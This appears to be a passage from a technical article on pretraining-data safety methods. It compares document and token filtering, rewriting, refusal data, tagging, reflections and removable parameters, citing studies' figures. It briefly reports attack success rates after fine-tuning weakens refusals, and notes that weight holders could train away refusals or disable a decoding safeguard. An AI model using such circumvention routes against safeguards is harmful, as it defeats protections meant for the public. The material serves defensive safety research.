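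Maini and colleagues combined two classifiers the other way round, taking the higher of their two scores for each document, so one high score was enough to count it as unsafe. One classifier was a language model following written instructions, and the other was a small trained classifier. If the imaginary filters above were combined this way and made independent errors, recall would rise to 96%, but the removal ratio would also rise to 41. Shared errors limit the gain here too, because the combination still misses any document that both classifiers miss. Both of Maini and colleagues' classifiers relied on the same scoring instructions, since the small one was trained on scores from another language model that had followed those instructions.

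### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Even a classifier that never mislabels a document removes benign text if it deletes whole documents. If a fraction m of the tokens in a flagged document is harmful, the filter removes (1 − m)/m benign tokens for each harmful one. For a textbook in which 5% of the tokens are harmful, it removes 19 benign tokens for each harmful one.

Rathi and Radford's document classifier for medical text flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Medical text was also scattered through the rest of the corpus, and only about 23% of documents contained none. A document filter therefore has to discard a lot of benign text or leave many medical passages in.

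To filter by token, they needed labels for individual tokens, which people rarely produce. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found about 600 medical features in an existing model and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, to catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. Running this on the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. It uses the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

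In a comparison of models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical ability, across the range of thresholds tested. The document classifier had a higher F1 score than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), but the two were scored on different tasks, and a document that is correctly removed can still be half benign text.

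The difference was much larger at 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. It would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's computation after document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 after token filtering. The second figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the trend line below the smallest model they trained, which used roughly 1/900 as much computation as the largest. Multiple-choice tests also suggest a large loss of medical ability, however. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, lost a little in biology and showed no noticeable drop in other subjects.

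Filtering by token doesn't remove the base-rate problem, because harmful tokens are still rare, but it lets the developer keep the benign text around harmful passages. Token filters may also miss text that is dangerous as a whole but whose individual parts look harmless. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, which aren't always the tokens from which a model learns a medical skill.

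#### Masking the loss or hiding the token

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of removing flagged tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the flagged token but isn't trained to predict it. The text that follows still makes sense, but the model may learn something about medicine from using flagged tokens as context. The second method also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

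Hiding tokens suppressed medical knowledge more thoroughly than masking them, and it produced the 7,000-fold figure. An attacker retraining the largest models on medical text needed more than four times as many tokens to undo hiding as to undo masking. But hiding also breaks context. When three words are hidden in a sentence about cell biology, the model has to learn to predict the rest without them, so a false positive harms training on the neighbouring tokens as well as losing the flagged one. Neither method frees any of the token budget, because the flagged positions still go through the model.

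Filtering only part of the training run is a poor way to waste less text. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through made it roughly ten times less effective.

#### How much do wrong labels matter?

To test the effect of classifier errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels, from medical to non-medical or vice versa, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on text filtered with the altered labels. Filtering became much less effective as the error rate began to rise, but further increases had less and less effect.

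The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of test tokens. Flipping 5% of the classifier's labels would raise that to about 15%, return one in twenty of the flagged tokens to training, and remove one in twenty of the others. For a rare target, the extra removal would be very large relative to the target, as in the earlier example, where a 5% false-positive rate gave a removal ratio of 53.

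Random flips are an odd way to simulate real mistakes, though, because they scatter the misses over the whole subject, so the model trains on a little of everything. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of text repeatedly, such as slang or an unfamiliar file format, which could leave the model weak on most of the subject but strong on one part of it.

Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels made only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels. When Rathi and Radford trained a larger token classifier on labels from a much smaller one, it did better than the smaller one, but document classifiers trained this way did worse than the ones that supplied their labels. These results matter for weapons topics, where good labels require scarce experts and existing models may not have convenient features to use.

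### Keeping flagged text but changing what it teaches

If the developer changes flagged documents instead of removing them, a false positive wastes much less benign text. But most of these methods also leave the harmful text in the training data.

Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite flagged pages as safer, more educational text, and produced more than 100 billion tokens of it. In one example, the model turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The page was a historical record, so deleting it would arguably have been a false positive. Rewriting it keeps the subject in the corpus, but not all the facts. The opening of the conversation omits the city and the year, and says that the victims were hanging from trees, which the original page doesn't mention.

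For the most harmful pages, they generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a related request, and then lessons on why such requests are wrong. They tested the results on models with 1.7 billion parameters that they had trained to refuse harmful requests and then trained further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. The figures are the share of attacks that got a harmful answer:

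| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewrites | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 23.0% |

Strict filtering alone made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think this is because it wasn't trained on any unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. But their filter was extreme, keeping only documents with a safety score of 0. In the Dolma 3 corpus, their classifier gives more than a fifth of documents a higher score, mostly 1 or 2. The test also measures whether a model goes along with a request, not whether it can give a useful answer. A model trained without any chemistry might agree to explain a nerve agent but give an incorrect explanation.

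Rewriting is therefore better suited to hateful or reckless text than to technical instructions. Maini and colleagues wanted the rewrites to preserve essential facts. Preserving them is the purpose of rewriting a page about a massacre, but a recipe for a toxin is dangerous because of its facts, which a thoughtful introduction doesn't change.

They also tried tagging, which keeps the original words. They inserted copies of a special marker, equal to 5% of the text's length, at random positions in text they had scored as unsafe. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten data, this cut the attack success rate to about 8%. A false positive adds only a few tokens and perhaps makes the model needlessly cautious about a harmless topic. But the model still trains on the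 harmful text, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can turn off the search procedure.

#### Adding a short reflection

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a similar method, in which a language model adds a reflection to each flagged document from the viewpoint of a well-behaved assistant. These reflections average 53 tokens and together added about 0.55% to the training text. Because a wrongly flagged document only gains a short reflection, the team could accept a classifier with low precision. They also added reflections to an equal amount of randomly chosen benign text so that the assistant's voice wouldn't appear only beside harmful material.

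The model couldn't use a reflection to predict the text after it, so it learned to predict the rest of the original document as if the reflection weren't there. But each annotated document had its own training window and a limit of 1,920 tokens, so a long page that the classifier wrongly flagged could lose its ending. Many of these windows were half empty, which left roughly a tenth of all positions in the run unused. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 processor-hours, compared with 579 for scoring a pool of text more than twice as large as the training corpus.

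Reflections make v, the loss from a false positive in the threshold rule, much smaller. The average annotated document had 1,041 tokens, so adding 53 uses about a twentieth as much of the token budget as deleting the page would. By itself, this would justify a far lower threshold, but flagging a harmful document also achieves less, because the model still trains on it as usual. If a reflection prevents only a twentieth of the harm that deletion would have prevented, the two changes cancel out and the threshold should stay where it was.

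How much harm a reflection prevents depends on the kind of harm. Models trained with reflections were harder to prompt into giving harmful answers than models trained on filtered text, so reflections may work better than deletion for preventing harmful behaviour. They probably do very little about dangerous knowledge, because the instructions are still in the training text and someone with the model's weights could train away its refusals.

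### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues also train on the harmful text, but try to confine knowledge of the target subject to a small set of parameters reserved in each layer. In their larger experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. Documents labelled as targets can change only the reserved parameters. For some of the text labelled benign, they switch these parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned about the target.

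The main advantage is with harmful documents that the classifier missed. Once the reserved parameters specialise in the subject, unlabelled documents about it mostly change those parameters too. In the experiment with Spanish and English children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. Across the settings they tried, with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, their largest model kept the equivalent of what it would have learned from 0.5% to 2% of the missed text, while a model trained with an ordinary filter would keep what it learned from all of it.

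So the method mainly reduces h, the harm done by a miss, and helps benign text only indirectly. A page wrongly labelled as a target trains parameters that the developer later deletes, so the released model loses what it learned from that page, much as it would with a filter. But if each miss does a fiftieth of the harm, the developer can raise the threshold and get fewer false positives. With the imaginary classifier from earlier, h/v would fall from 100 to 2, and the developer would move from the middle threshold to the high one. On the 10-trillion-token corpus, that reduces the benign text flagged from 100 billion tokens to 10 billion.

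The method makes training less efficient. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and compared it with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

| | General knowledge | Subjects close to biology |
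|---|---|---|
| Reserved parameters | 5% | 38% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% |

The negative numbers mean the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because they trained on more general text in place of what the filter removed. Reserving parameters removed more biology than either filter but did over five times as much damage to neighbouring subjects as the weak filter. That makes it a poor choice for a developer whose main worry is losing good chemistry and medicine, unless the classifier misses a lot.

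It also requires the developer to secure the version of the model from before the deletion, which is dangerous because it contains whatever the model learned from the harmful text. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a developer could give trusted biologists this full model and everyone else the reduced one, in which case the benign text that trained the reserved parameters wouldn't be wasted. But under their strictest settings, the full model did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation.

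These results come from models far smaller than current ones. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but the target subjects were common, with biology making up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text. If a subject makes up a thousandth of that share, there may be too little text for the reserved parameters to specialise in it.

### Replacing removed documents with text from the same field

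A developer who deletes documents can at least replace them with approved text on the same subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this during annealing, using documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

Whether this adds new text depends on where the replacements come from. The blocklist flagged about 8.3 million annealing documents, of which the classifier rejected 4.4 million and approved 3.9 million. If the replacements came from those 3.9 million, which were already in the mixture, the model would read each one a little more than twice and get no new text. The blocklist had also removed 34.5 million documents from the pretraining corpus, and any that the classifier approved would have been new to the model.

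Repeated tokens are nearly as useful as fresh ones at first, but become less useful with more passes. In the earlier example, a filter removed 16 billion of a corpus's 20 billion virology tokens. If the developer had planned one pass over virology, keeping the total at 20 billion would take five passes over the remaining 4 billion. With Muennighoff and colleagues' constant of 15.4, those five passes are equivalent to about 18 billion fresh tokens, a loss of 10%. If the developer had planned four passes, keeping the total at 80 billion would take 20 passes over the remaining text, and effective virology data would fall by about 36%.

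Those percentages don't account for differences in what virology texts cover. The remaining fifth least resembles the filter's target, and training on it 20 times won't teach the model a method described only in the other four-fifths. Rewriting the remaining papers as lectures or exam questions gives the model more varied practice and may slow memorisation, but it adds no facts that weren't already in those papers.

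Replacement also brings back some harmful text. In the example of 100,000 documents, the classifier caught 80% of the targets among the documents the blocklist flagged. It cleared 7,480 flagged documents, including 192 targets it missed. That is 2.6%, compared with about 1% in the unfiltered corpus and 0.02% among the documents the blocklist didn't flag. A developer who takes extra biology text from the cleared documents is therefore using the part of the approved text with the highest share of missed targets. A lower classifier threshold would reduce that share, but it would also leave fewer cleared documents and require more repetition.
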